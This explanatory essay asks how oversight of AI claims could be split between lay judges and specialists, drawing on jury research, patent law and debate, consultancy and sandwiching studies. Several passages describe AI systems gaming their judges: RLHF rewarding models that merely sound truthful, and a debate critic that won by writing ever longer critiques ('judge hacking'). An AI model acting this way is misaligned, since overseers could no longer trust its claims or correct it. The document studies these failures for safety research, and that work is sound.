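# Dividing the oversight of AI claims between lay judges and specialists

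## Why people are asked to judge AI claims they cannot check

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people check what it produces and correct it when it is wrong. Much of this work is judging claims. A system may state that a program does what the user asked for, or that a symptom doesn't need a doctor's attention, and someone, often with no training in the subject, has to decide whether to believe it. Courts have faced a similar problem for centuries, because they put disputes about medicine, machinery and accounts before juries of ordinary citizens.

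A *lay judge* is anyone, such as a juror, who decides whether a claim is right without training in its subject. A *specialist adjudicator* is a person or panel with that training who makes the decision. An expert witness has the training but only argues or informs, and someone else decides.

### How human judgment enters AI systems

A modern language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well. People also choose the training data, audit the finished system and monitor it in use. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five weaknesses in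 all this human supervision: bias, contested values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. Replacing lay judges with specialists would directly address only the limited expertise.

A computer can check some of an AI's work, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running a program against a set of tests. But a program that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain. In a post introducing their team's paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind call such qualities "fuzzy" and say that much of the behaviour people care about is fuzzy too. A person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge these qualities.

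People can misjudge an AI system's output when assessing it takes knowledge they lack. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If such a person prefers a neatly commented program that fails to a plain one that works, training pushes the model towards neat comments. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but a *systematic error*, which many judges make in the same direction, remains even when more judges are added.

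People may reward features such as length, persuasiveness and agreement with their own views instead of correctness, according to Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if judges cannot tell true outputs from false ones at all, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Safety research is also affected. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that any research that is hard to supervise will contain systematic, undetected errors, whether humans or AI systems do it, and that the AI systems' errors will be harder to find.

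### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the supervision has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Most of the proposals share the idea that AISI describes as reducing harder problems to easier ones that human judgment can handle.

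The best-known proposal is *debate*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing as the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to look for flaws in what the other has said.

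In one example, two AI systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns.

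The debaters in the example had an incentive to bring up both the passport problem and its solution, so a lay judge did not need to think of either. Feeling certain is a poor reason for the judge to end the debate, because this judge would have ended it too early, either after Bob's first word or after Alice's objection. The rules also keep the debate narrow. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bob's objection was good. A long dispute can therefore shrink to one point that the judge is able to decide.

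Whether the winner is right depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state openly, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Debate is primarily a way of training AI systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a plan in which two systems debate, a human judges, and developers reward the systems based on the judgment, so that the systems become habitually honest if honesty wins. After training, Irving and colleagues note, a user can take the system's opening answer without staging a debate. Researchers who want to measure how well judges do usually assign the answers instead, so that one debater must defend the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

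To test whether the opponent adds anything, Michael and colleagues compared debate with a protocol they called *consultancy*, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The judge knows this and may ask questions before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy has the same structure as an everyday situation, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It is more pessimistic than everyday use, because an ordinary assistant is not instructed to mislead its user half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it for that reason, as a worst case of what RLHF might produce. Human judges have generally done better with debate than with consultancy, most recently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but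 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), though the advantage does not appear with every kind of debater.

### Testing oversight when someone knows the answer

All these methods are for situations in which nobody can check the system's answer, so they are hard to test, because a test needs someone who knows whether the judge was right. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which one group of people knows less than the model and another knows more. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model sits between the two groups.

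Bowman and colleagues divided the proposal into three roles. The non-experts use the oversight method under test to get reliable work out of the model, and stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but does not reliably use it well. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the result. For example, people with no clinical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Clinicians would then score the advice. The exercise is informative because the non-experts, without expert help, are in the position everyone would be in with a system that outperformed all human experts.

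In practice, researchers often use an answer key instead of experts and create the participants' ignorance artificially. For one of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Michael and colleagues let only the debaters see the story, a condition known as an *information gap*. Such gaps are easy to control, but they differ from a lack of expertise. A judge could close an information gap by reading the story, but one who has not studied pharmacology might read the whole file on a drug and still not understand it. Michael and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far their result extends to gaps in expertise.

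Finding people who reliably don't know a subject is also harder than it looks. Bowman and colleagues had five participants for each task, and on each task one of the five, working without the model, did far better than the other four and better than the model. On exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the rest. The researchers left both of these people out of the results because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own.

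Sandwiching also reaches a limit once a model outperforms every human at a task, because no expert remains to score the outcome. Cotra's working assumption is that techniques that succeeded across many sandwiches have a good chance of continuing to work, but she says she is very unsure what checking this would involve. A commenter on her post was more pessimistic and pointed out that the problem is old. A business owner who knows no law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business, and after centuries of practice, owners who also understand contracts still tend to get better ones.

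### The trial as a model

Trial by jury is an older arrangement for having people decide difficult matters they have not studied. In the form that the United States inherited from England, a jury of lay people usually decides *questions of fact*, which concern what happened, while a professional judge decides *questions of law*, which concern what the rules mean.

Suppose a patient sues a drug company because she believes its drug damaged her liver. The jurors decide questions of fact, such as whether the drug caused the damage and whether the company knew of the danger when it sold the drug. The judge decides questions of law, such as whether the company owed a warning to patients or only to their doctors. The judge then explains the law to the jurors, who apply it to the facts. The judge also decides which evidence the jurors may hear, a task known as *gatekeeping*.

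The judge and jurors are unlikely to know much about livers, so expert witnesses supply that knowledge. An ordinary witness mostly reports what she saw or heard, while an expert witness may offer an opinion, for instance that the drug was the probable cause. In American trials each side normally chooses and pays its own experts, so the jury tends to hear two qualified people who disagree.

According to Michael and colleagues, the rationale for this adversarial system is that a zealous advocate on each side will bring out the best evidence for that side. They also list common complaints that outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and money, that lawyers ambush each other with withheld evidence, and that trials become so slow and costly that people settle against their own interests. Many other countries use an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. AI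 developers cannot simply copy it because they would need an AI system that already had a reliable incentive to seek the truth, and producing such a system is the problem they are trying to solve.

AI researchers have compared AI oversight to a jury trial from the start. In its 2018 announcement of *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI argued that a human may be able to tell which of two systems has the better argument even when both understand the problem better than the human does, and compared this to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The comparison holds because in both settings a lay judge listens to two competing parties who know more and can expose each other's mistakes. Some complaints about trials apply less to AI debate, because developers can use the same model for both sides, which removes the difference in skill, and can run debates far longer than any court would allow.

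The comparison with juries has other limits. A lawsuit has to end with a winner. If the evidence leaves the jurors undecided, the burden of proof determines which side loses, and if they cannot agree, the usual remedy is another trial before a new jury. An overseer of an AI system can instead decline to act on a claim, demand more evidence or pass the question to a specialist, a step called *escalation*. Michael and colleagues built some of this freedom into their protocol by having judges give a probability for each answer instead of a verdict, hoping that judges whom the debate had only confused would say so. Work may stop while the overseer waits, and this freedom helps only if she notices that she does not know the answer.

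The other, more worrying difference is that developers can train an AI debater against the same judge, or a model of that judge, over many rounds, reinforcing whatever wins. Trial lawyers also learn what moves juries, but each jury is new to them and hears them once. In the paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post introduces, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as its unchanging judge. With no opponent, the model's reward went up while its share of correct answers went down. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. In early runs, though, the critic learned to exploit the judge too, winning almost every time with longer and longer critiques until the researchers capped their length. Carro and colleagues call this kind of exploitation of a judge's biases *judge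 hacking*. The judge in this experiment was a machine, but human debate judges also have exploitable habits, and Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric alone could shift their verdicts.

In the debate game, a single human decides what the question means, which statements are relevant, whether the technical points hold up and who wins. A court has rules about who answers which questions, so one lay person doesn't have to answer them all. Judging AI claims could be divided in the same way. For example, an AI system might report that a software update closes a security hole and is safe to install on a hospital's computers. Judging whether the update closes the hole takes a programmer, but anyone can check a log to see whether the tests ran. The ward staff know better than any programmer how long they could manage without patient records. Should each part of such a claim go to a lay judge, a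 specialist, or a lay judge for whom someone has first broken it into smaller questions?

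## What makes a question need expertise

American courts must decide whether a question needs expertise whenever one side wants to call an expert witness. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) allows expert opinion only if it will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. An official note to the rule gives a test from the legal scholar Mason Ladd, which is whether an untrained person could decide the particular issue "intelligently and to the best possible degree" without help from someone who knows the subject. If so, the issue is a matter of common knowledge and an expert would not help.

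The test applies to one issue at a time, so a case about pharmacology can contain many issues that need no pharmacologist. It is also stricter than it looks, because people can nearly always produce some answer, and the test is whether a specialist's help would have led them to a better one. But Ladd does not say what the untrained person might be missing, which determines what kind of help would be useful.

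### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why a person's direct answer may be wrong. The person may be biased. She may lack knowledge of the field. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes detailed knowledge of medicine and law. The question may need more thinking than a human can do, as with designing the best transit system for a city. Or the correct answer may depend on the practices of a particular community.

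Their example of this last problem is the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher can find this out by asking people who have played how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Another community might give a different answer.

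A specialist mainly supplies knowledge that lay judges lack, and sometimes cannot supply even that, because some questions draw on more fields than any one person has mastered. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. A transit engineer will discard bad plans faster than a passer-by, but she cannot compare every possible network either. An economist who has studied trust games for years still has to ask the members of a community what they consider fair.

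### Seven kinds of question

The claim about the hospital's software update contains questions of all seven kinds.

| What answering takes | Example | Can a lay judge answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a statement against a source | Does the log show that the tests ran? | Usually alone |
| Everyday inference | If someone changed the program after the tests, did the tests cover the change? | Alone, on familiar subjects |
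| Judging sincerity | Is the engineer who approved the update hiding something? | Alone for a human witness, hardly at all for an AI system |
| Background knowledge | How dangerous is this security hole on a hospital network? | With help, if it leads to something she can check |
| Judging a method | Could these tests have found the hole? | Obvious flaws only; the rest needs a specialist |
| Long computation | Does the program behave safely on every possible input? | Not at all, and a specialist needs a computer |
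| Weighing values | Is closing the hole worth a night without patient records? | With help, in the form of reliable forecasts |

Checking a statement against its source suits lay judges best, and there are many errors for them to catch. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and references in medical writing. About 17% misrepresented the source, and 8% did so seriously. One paper cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, an error that anyone who looked could have found. Baethge and Jergas say that such checks are often straightforward, though they work in medicine and may find the checks easier than other people would.

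The judge has to read the passage, because a link can open and look relevant without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that such links can create a false sense of trust in AI research reports. She also has to check whether the claim is broader than the passage. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts and found that most of the ten models they tested stated the results too broadly, even when told to be accurate. For example, a model might turn a result in adults under 65 into a result in adults generally.

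Some source checks need background knowledge. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared the judgments of two physicians with those of an automated checker on whether medical records and guidance supported 300 claims by AI models. Most of the disagreements involved a small medical inference. For instance, one source advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the model concluded that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no change of dose. Strictly, the source covers only patients below 30. The physicians tended to accept such steps because they could supply the missing knowledge, but a lay judge cannot tell a safe step from a dangerous one.

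Everyday inference causes trouble when a subject feels familiar but isn't. A juror who knows nothing about kidneys is likely to realise it, but most jurors would say they know how memory works. In *Commonwealth v. Gomes* (2015), however, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court concluded from the research that common sense is not enough to tell reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones, partly because some of the findings are counterintuitive.

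Judging sincerity is a traditional strength of juries. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Model Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification* (2026) tell jurors to consider whether the witness was trying to tell the truth and, separately, whether the witness might have made an honest mistake. A lay judge has very little evidence for deciding whether an AI system is trying to tell the truth. A written answer has no tone of voice or eye contact, and Irving and Askell want debate experiments to remove such signals because they would not carry over to AI. A system that has learned only to sound truthful could also mislead without doing anything a juror would recognise as lying.

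Untrained people do badly without help on questions that need background knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowds of non-specialists can label simple images but cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Help works only if it leads to facts that the judge can look up or recognise as true. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not, where no argument can help her. The helper also has to know what the judge has misunderstood. In one of their informal trials, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misread the question and therefore sided with the liar. The honest debater never found out about the misreading, so Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next trial.

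Judging a method is harder still, because the worst flaws are often omissions, which a lay judge may not know to look for. In federal courts, jurors share this task with the trial judge. Under Rule 702, the side offering an expert must satisfy the trial judge that the testimony probably rests on reliable methods, properly applied, before jurors hear it.

It makes sense to let a computer do a long computation and have people check that it worked on the right problem. Weighing values is different, because training in a subject doesn't give anyone special authority over what other people should care about.

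### Should the hospital switch drugs?

Suppose an AI report recommends that a hospital move its patients from an older blood thinner to a new one. According to the report, a trial showed a third less bleeding, and the gain is worth the cost. The recommendation depends on five questions: whether the report quotes the trial correctly, whether the trial's design could show the effect, whether the effect would hold for this hospital's patients, whether the cost figure is right, and whether the reduction in bleeding is worth that cost.

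If an AI cites a trial to say that a new drug causes "a third less" bleeding, a lay judge can check the quotation. She finds the figure in the published trial and makes sure that "bleeding" means the same thing there as in the AI's claim, since trials often count major and minor bleeds separately. She should also copy out the raw numbers. If 3 in 100 patients bled on the old drug and 2 in 100 on the new one, "a third less" is accurate, but whoever decides whether to use the new drug will want to know that the difference is one patient in a hundred.

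The trial's design should go to a specialist in clinical trials. A lay judge could confirm that the researchers assigned patients to the two drugs at random, but she could easily misread the strength of the evidence. In *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, Karakasis, Gómez-Huelgas and colleagues (2026) pooled research on a real version of this choice, in which frail elderly patients with an irregular heartbeat moved from older drugs such as warfarin to newer ones. The 57,099 patients came from only four studies, two of them not randomised, and the results varied so much that Karakasis and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for every outcome. The number of patients would probably have reassured someone without training.

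The same drugs show why a clinician should decide whether the effect applies to a particular group of patients. Guidelines generally prefer the newer drugs, which cause less bleeding inside the skull. *Antithrombotic management of patients with atrial fibrillation* warned that this advantage might not extend to frail elderly patients. Few of them had taken part in the main trials, and they often take many other medicines and have relatively less muscle and more fat. The Dutch trial FRAIL-AF later tested switching from the older drugs to the newer ones in 1,330 frail patients aged 75 or over. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity* reports that switching raised the rate of significant bleeding by 69%, or about one extra patient with a bleed for every 17 who switched, and did not reduce clots. A hospital that switched such patients because of the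 general finding could have increased their bleeding.

A lay judge could compare the ages of the trial's patients with those of the hospital's, but she would be unlikely to think of muscle and fat. Telling her about FRAIL-AF would not be enough either, because she might apply its result too widely. *Hypertension, Atrial Fibrillation, and Orthostatic Hypotension in Older Adults* cautions that the patients in FRAIL-AF were already established on an older drug, and that switching may still suit those whose treatment is poorly controlled.

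The hospital's choice of specialist matters because expertise that only roughly fits a topic seems to make people easier to sway. A trial statistician, for example, may know little about frailty. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts reviewed points where they had disagreed with an AI model about the relevance of material in a research report. The experts adopted the model's answer more often when the topic was near their field than when it was squarely within it. The exercise was small, with ten questions in each group, and the experts may sometimes have been right to change their answers. Still, a hospital that wants an independent check on an AI report should look for a clinician who treats frail patients on blood thinners.

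A lay judge can check the cost figure with some help. Once the finance office has listed the items, anyone can compare the prices with the hospital's contracts and redo the sum. But a lay judge might not notice a missing item. For example, patients on warfarin need regular blood tests, and a fair comparison subtracts the cost of those tests from the price of switching. A pharmacist could quickly point this out, and the lay judge could then check it.

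After hearing from patients, the people who answer for the hospital's budget should decide whether the trade is worth making. A doctor who has treated both strokes and serious bleeds knows what they are like, and the board should hear that from her. But she can't determine from her training whether preventing a bleed is worth more than whatever else the money would buy, such as another nurse on the night shift, because that depends on what this hospital and its patients care about.

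### Markman and the better-placed judge

In *Markman v. Westview Instruments, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court divided a technical dispute in a similar way. Markman sued Westview for infringing his patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's. According to the patent, the system could "maintain an inventory total". Westview replied that its product tracked invoices and money, not clothes, so much depended on what "inventory" meant. The jury heard a witness explain the patent's language and found for Markman, but the trial judge overrode the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes themselves.

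The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the judge should decide what a patent's terms mean. The jury still decides whether the defendant's product matches the patent as the judge has interpreted it. The Constitution protects the right to a jury in such lawsuits, but the Court found no clear historical practice on who should interpret disputed terms. It called interpreting a technical term after hearing evidence a "mongrel practice", neither purely a matter of fact nor purely one of law. So, besides precedent, it considered whether the judge or the jury was "better positioned" to decide, a test it had used in an earlier case.

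Markman argued that jurors should decide what the word meant because experts had testified about it, and juries are good at telling which witness to believe. The Court doubted that judging witnesses' credibility would often settle the question. A definition has to fit the whole patent, so an honest and confident expert can still propose one that conflicts with another passage. Finding the conflict takes practice in reading legal documents, which judges have. Apart from accuracy, the Court was concerned that different juries might read the same patent differently, when other businesses need to know what it covers.

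The judge in such a case may know no more about dry cleaning or computers than the jurors do, but he is better placed because the question is how to read a technical document. An AI claim may likewise need a specialist in something other than its apparent subject, as the hospital's claim about a drug needed someone who understands trials. The Court's evidence that judges read patents better was weak, however. It relied mainly on a judge's statement from 1849 and saw no reason to think that anything had changed.

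### Questions that do not stay in one category

Whether someone was negligent depends partly on what happened and partly on a standard of conduct. If a customer slips on a wet floor, jurors can decide both parts because they know how careful a shop ought to be. If a surgeon damages a nerve, jurors may be able to establish what she did but not what a competent surgeon would have done. According to *§ 24.09 Key Points*, from an evidence textbook, malpractice cases frequently require expert testimony on the standard of care for this reason. It makes sense to ask specialists what good practice is and leave the rest to lay judges, but this risks letting a profession with lax habits set its own standard.

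Value judgments are hard to assign when they rest on technical forecasts. If the hospital's board approves the new drug because it expects ten fewer bleeds a year, and the real number is zero, the board has weighed the drug's cost against a benefit that doesn't exist. One remedy is for the board to say in advance how many bleeds the switch would have to prevent to justify its cost. A specialist can then estimate whether it would prevent that many, without deciding what a bleed is worth. This is harder when a drug affects several outcomes, such as preventing strokes but causing more bleeding, because the board would need a threshold for every combination.

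For other questions, the need for an expert changes over time. *§ 24.02 Subject Matter Requirement* (2018), from Understanding Evidence, quotes the legal scholar Maguire, who observed in 1947 that courts had needed experts on cars, aeroplanes and radio not long before, but that such evidence would by then be superfluous. Massachusetts courts have also changed how they handle eyewitness memory. In *Commonwealth v. Francis* (1983), the trial judge refused to let jurors hear a psychologist on the subject, although he considered her "eminently well qualified". By 2015 the state's highest court had found near consensus among scientists on several principles of memory, and it decided that judges should simply tell jurors about them.

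Most jurors still had not learned the science. Specialists had settled some general points, and the court turned those points into instructions that lay people could apply in case after case. A hospital could likewise have a clinician write a standing rule, such as "Before applying a drug trial to frail patients, check whether it included any." Such rules need updating. The Massachusetts court revised its instructions in 2026 to reflect newer research, and made them shorter and plainer.

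Courts often have to guess what laypeople know. Cox (2026), in *Judging What Jurors Know*, notes that courts looking at the same research on false confessions have disagreed about whether jurors already understand the subject. A survey he cites found that laypeople thought interrogation techniques less coercive than specialists did, which suggests that the courts that excluded experts had guessed wrong. He proposes a 20-to-30-minute hearing after jury selection to consider what these particular jurors know. Overseers of AI systems could go further and give their lay judges test questions with known answers before deciding what to send them.

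### The disputed line between facts and values

Dividing oversight this way requires people to tell technical questions from questions of values. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone building an AI system can separate the two cleanly. For example, a system can follow a rule that refers to gender only if it recognises gender accurately. They cite a study of commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men but on up to 34% of Black women. A specialist can measure those error rates, but someone must also judge how much each group's errors matter to decide whether the classifier is accurate enough to use.

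The hospital's evidence contains similar hidden choices. The main outcome that Karakasis and colleagues analysed combined strokes and other clots, major bleeding and death, so a patient who bled and recovered counted as one event, the same as a patient who died. They did this for an ordinary scientific reason, to stay consistent with the studies they were pooling. But treating the two events alike is also a judgment about how bad each one is, and that judgment is part of the question about the trial's design, which looked purely technical.

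Whoever decides which questions are technical also gains some power over the answers. They can exclude lay people by calling a question technical, or let lay people ignore what specialists know by calling it a matter of values. In Markman, judges decided that judges were better placed than juries to interpret patent terms. These are good reasons to distrust a fixed list of technical questions, but sorting can still be useful because specialists can often separate their choices from their findings. Besides the combined figure, Karakasis and colleagues reported bleeding, clots and deaths separately, so a hospital board could give each its own weight. But the board probably wouldn't realise that the combined figure contained a choice unless a specialist, or an opponent in a debate, pointed it out.

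## How well juries decide technical cases

Courts rarely find out whether a jury was right. Hans (2025) points out in *Juries Judging Science* that many cases have no single correct verdict, because the outcome also depends on which witnesses the jurors believed and how they interpreted the facts. Researchers therefore ask trial judges how they would have decided the same cases, stage mock trials to test what jurors understood, or study the jurors of real trials through interviews and recordings.

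Comparing juries with judges uses real verdicts, but when both make the same mistake, their agreement counts as a success. A comprehension test has known correct answers, but a juror can fail it and still reach a sensible verdict, or pass it and ignore what she knows. In a mock trial the researchers control the evidence, but the trial is short and the verdict has no real consequences. Interviews and recordings show how real jurors reasoned, but someone still has to judge whether they reasoned well.

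### Comparing the jury's verdict with the judge's

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the classic comparison of judges' and juries' verdicts in *The American Jury* (1966). For 3,576 criminal trials in the 1950s, 555 judges reported the jury's verdict and the one they would have given themselves. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened. Kalven and Zeisel counted each jury that could not agree on a verdict as half a conviction and half an acquittal. Judges and juries also agreed in 78% of civil trials, and the disagreements there did not favor either side by much.

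*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Critics had complained that Kalven and Zeisel relied only on judges' accounts of juries, so the new study also surveyed jurors and lawyers. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of 318 trials, and in most of the disagreements the jury again acquitted when the judge would have convicted. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% around Phoenix, perhaps partly because different kinds of case reach trial in different places.

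Most of the disagreement between judges and juries seems to come from how much proof each required. When judges rated the prosecution's evidence at 4 on a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that juries feel free to follow their own values in close cases, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisits. Under either explanation, a jury can disagree with the judge without misunderstanding the case.

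If jurors got lost in difficult cases, they should disagree with judges more often in those cases. But Kalven and Zeisel found similar rates of disagreement in easy and difficult trials, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence or complex law explained the disagreements. Heuer and Penrod (*Trial Complexity*, 1994) ran a field experiment in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, randomly choosing which juries could take notes or question witnesses in writing. According to Hans, they too found that complexity had no effect on how often judge and jury agreed.

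This is good evidence that jurors do not simply guess in difficult cases, because guesses would have drifted away from the judge's verdicts. It is weaker evidence that they understood the science, because a judge who has never studied chemistry is also a layperson on that subject and may make the same mistake as the jury. Hans defends the comparison because the judge would decide the case if the jury did not. That is reasonable for a court choosing between the two, but someone overseeing an AI system needs to know how often laypeople are right.

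Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, estimated accuracy from the agreement rate. Leaving out hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 77% of the newer trials. Both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed 62% of the time even if their verdicts had been unrelated. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives *p* ≈ 0.87, or about one wrong verdict in eight.

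The equation has a second solution, 0.13, in which judge and jury agree mainly because both are usually wrong. Spencer uses the higher solution, 0.87, knowing that it may overstate juries' accuracy. Shared errors would also raise agreement without raising accuracy, so if judges are at least as accurate as juries, 87% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. He applies the figure only to the trials in the sample, which were not randomly selected.

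### Juries in long technical trials

Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, reviewed 13 trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had examined closely. The subjects included asbestos, polluted groundwater, junk bonds and trade secrets. Hans reports that Lempert rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as low in defensibility. In the trade-secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet all but one of them favoured a sensible verdict. A fair decision did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a chemist would.

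The jury in the asbestos trial did worse. The plaintiffs had varying degrees of asbestosis, a lung disease, and their expert testified that it was progressive. The jurors therefore awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The disease varies, but the defence called no witness to explain this. Lempert attributes the error mainly to the defence's strategy. That may be fair to the jurors, but it would not reassure anyone who relied on their decision. A lay judge in an AI debate would be just as vulnerable to this kind of error if the honest debater left out a crucial fact.

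Lempert's ratings are one scholar's opinion, and a verdict can be defensible without being right. Other researchers have viewed juries less favorably. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, cite interviews with jurors from an asbestos case who had misunderstood some of the scientific evidence about how asbestosis develops. They also cite a study of a jury that did not fully understand a case involving toxicology and epidemiology, though the lawyers and the judge's instructions may have contributed.

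Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causation, and only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience. During deliberation, jurors who had mastered the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. These juries were working on the substance of the evidence, although we can't tell from their questions whether they reached the right answers.

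### The mitochondrial DNA experiment

Hans and colleagues tested comprehension directly. They recruited 480 people who had answered jury summonses in Wilmington, Delaware, showed them a 70-minute film of a robbery trial adapted from a real Connecticut case, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. In the film, a masked man robbed a bank and threw away his sweatshirt, and the police found two hairs in its hood. The researchers made the other evidence ambiguous so that the verdict would depend heavily on DNA.

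Most forensic DNA tests use DNA from the cell's nucleus, which can distinguish almost everyone except identical twins. Two hairs may not contain enough nuclear DNA, so the laboratory in this case tested mitochondrial DNA, which lies outside the nucleus and passes from mother to child. Relatives in the same maternal line share it, and unrelated people can match by chance. The defendant's DNA matched, which placed the defendant in a group of possible sources of the hairs.

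The experts disagreed about how many local men the test could not rule out. The FBI's analyst testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match, which meant about six men in the area. The defence's expert put the number at about 57 because of *heteroplasmy*, a condition in which one person carries two slightly different versions of the DNA. To allow for it, the FBI does not rule a man out if his DNA differs from the sample at a single point, so a fair count must include these near matches. The prosecutor answered that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant did not have it. He was wrong, because the dispute was about how many *other* men the test could not rule out.

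Jurors did well on points that nobody disputed. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA identifies people better than mitochondrial DNA does, which both experts and both lawyers had told them. More impressively, 90% ruled out the defendant's half-brother, a false lead planted by the researchers, although neither the lawyers nor the experts discussed him. He had the same father as the defendant but a different mother, so he would not be expected to share the defendant's mitochondrial DNA.

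Before deliberation, jurors averaged 5.6 correct answers on eight factual questions. Guessing every answer would have yielded an average of nearly four, though jurors could also answer "don't know". Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy. After deliberation, about two-thirds correctly said that it still mattered even though the defendant did not have it. But the recordings show jurors in several groups repeating the prosecutor's mistake. One said that the defendant's not having it "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". Some juries may have reasoned worse than the test scores suggest.

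The average score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 after deliberation. Some of the clearest gains were on details that one juror could tell another. For example, the share of jurors who knew that the test compares about 600 base pairs, the units of a DNA sequence, rose from 58% to 69%. Every jury deliberated, so part of the overall gain could have come from answering the same questions twice. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education gained the most.

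Education made more difference than deliberation. Jurors with more schooling scored higher, and among those with similar schooling, jurors who had taken more mathematics and science courses did better. Jurors who distrusted science scored lower. Those who understood the DNA evidence better also thought the defendant more likely to be guilty, perhaps because they recognised how strong it was. Hans and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as educated jurors generally favouring the prosecution.

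*Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) reports that 20 of the 60 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 hung after watching the same film. The researchers had expected a split because they had designed a close case. Even so, a defendant's fate in a case like this one would depend heavily on which eight people heard it.

### Errors about probability

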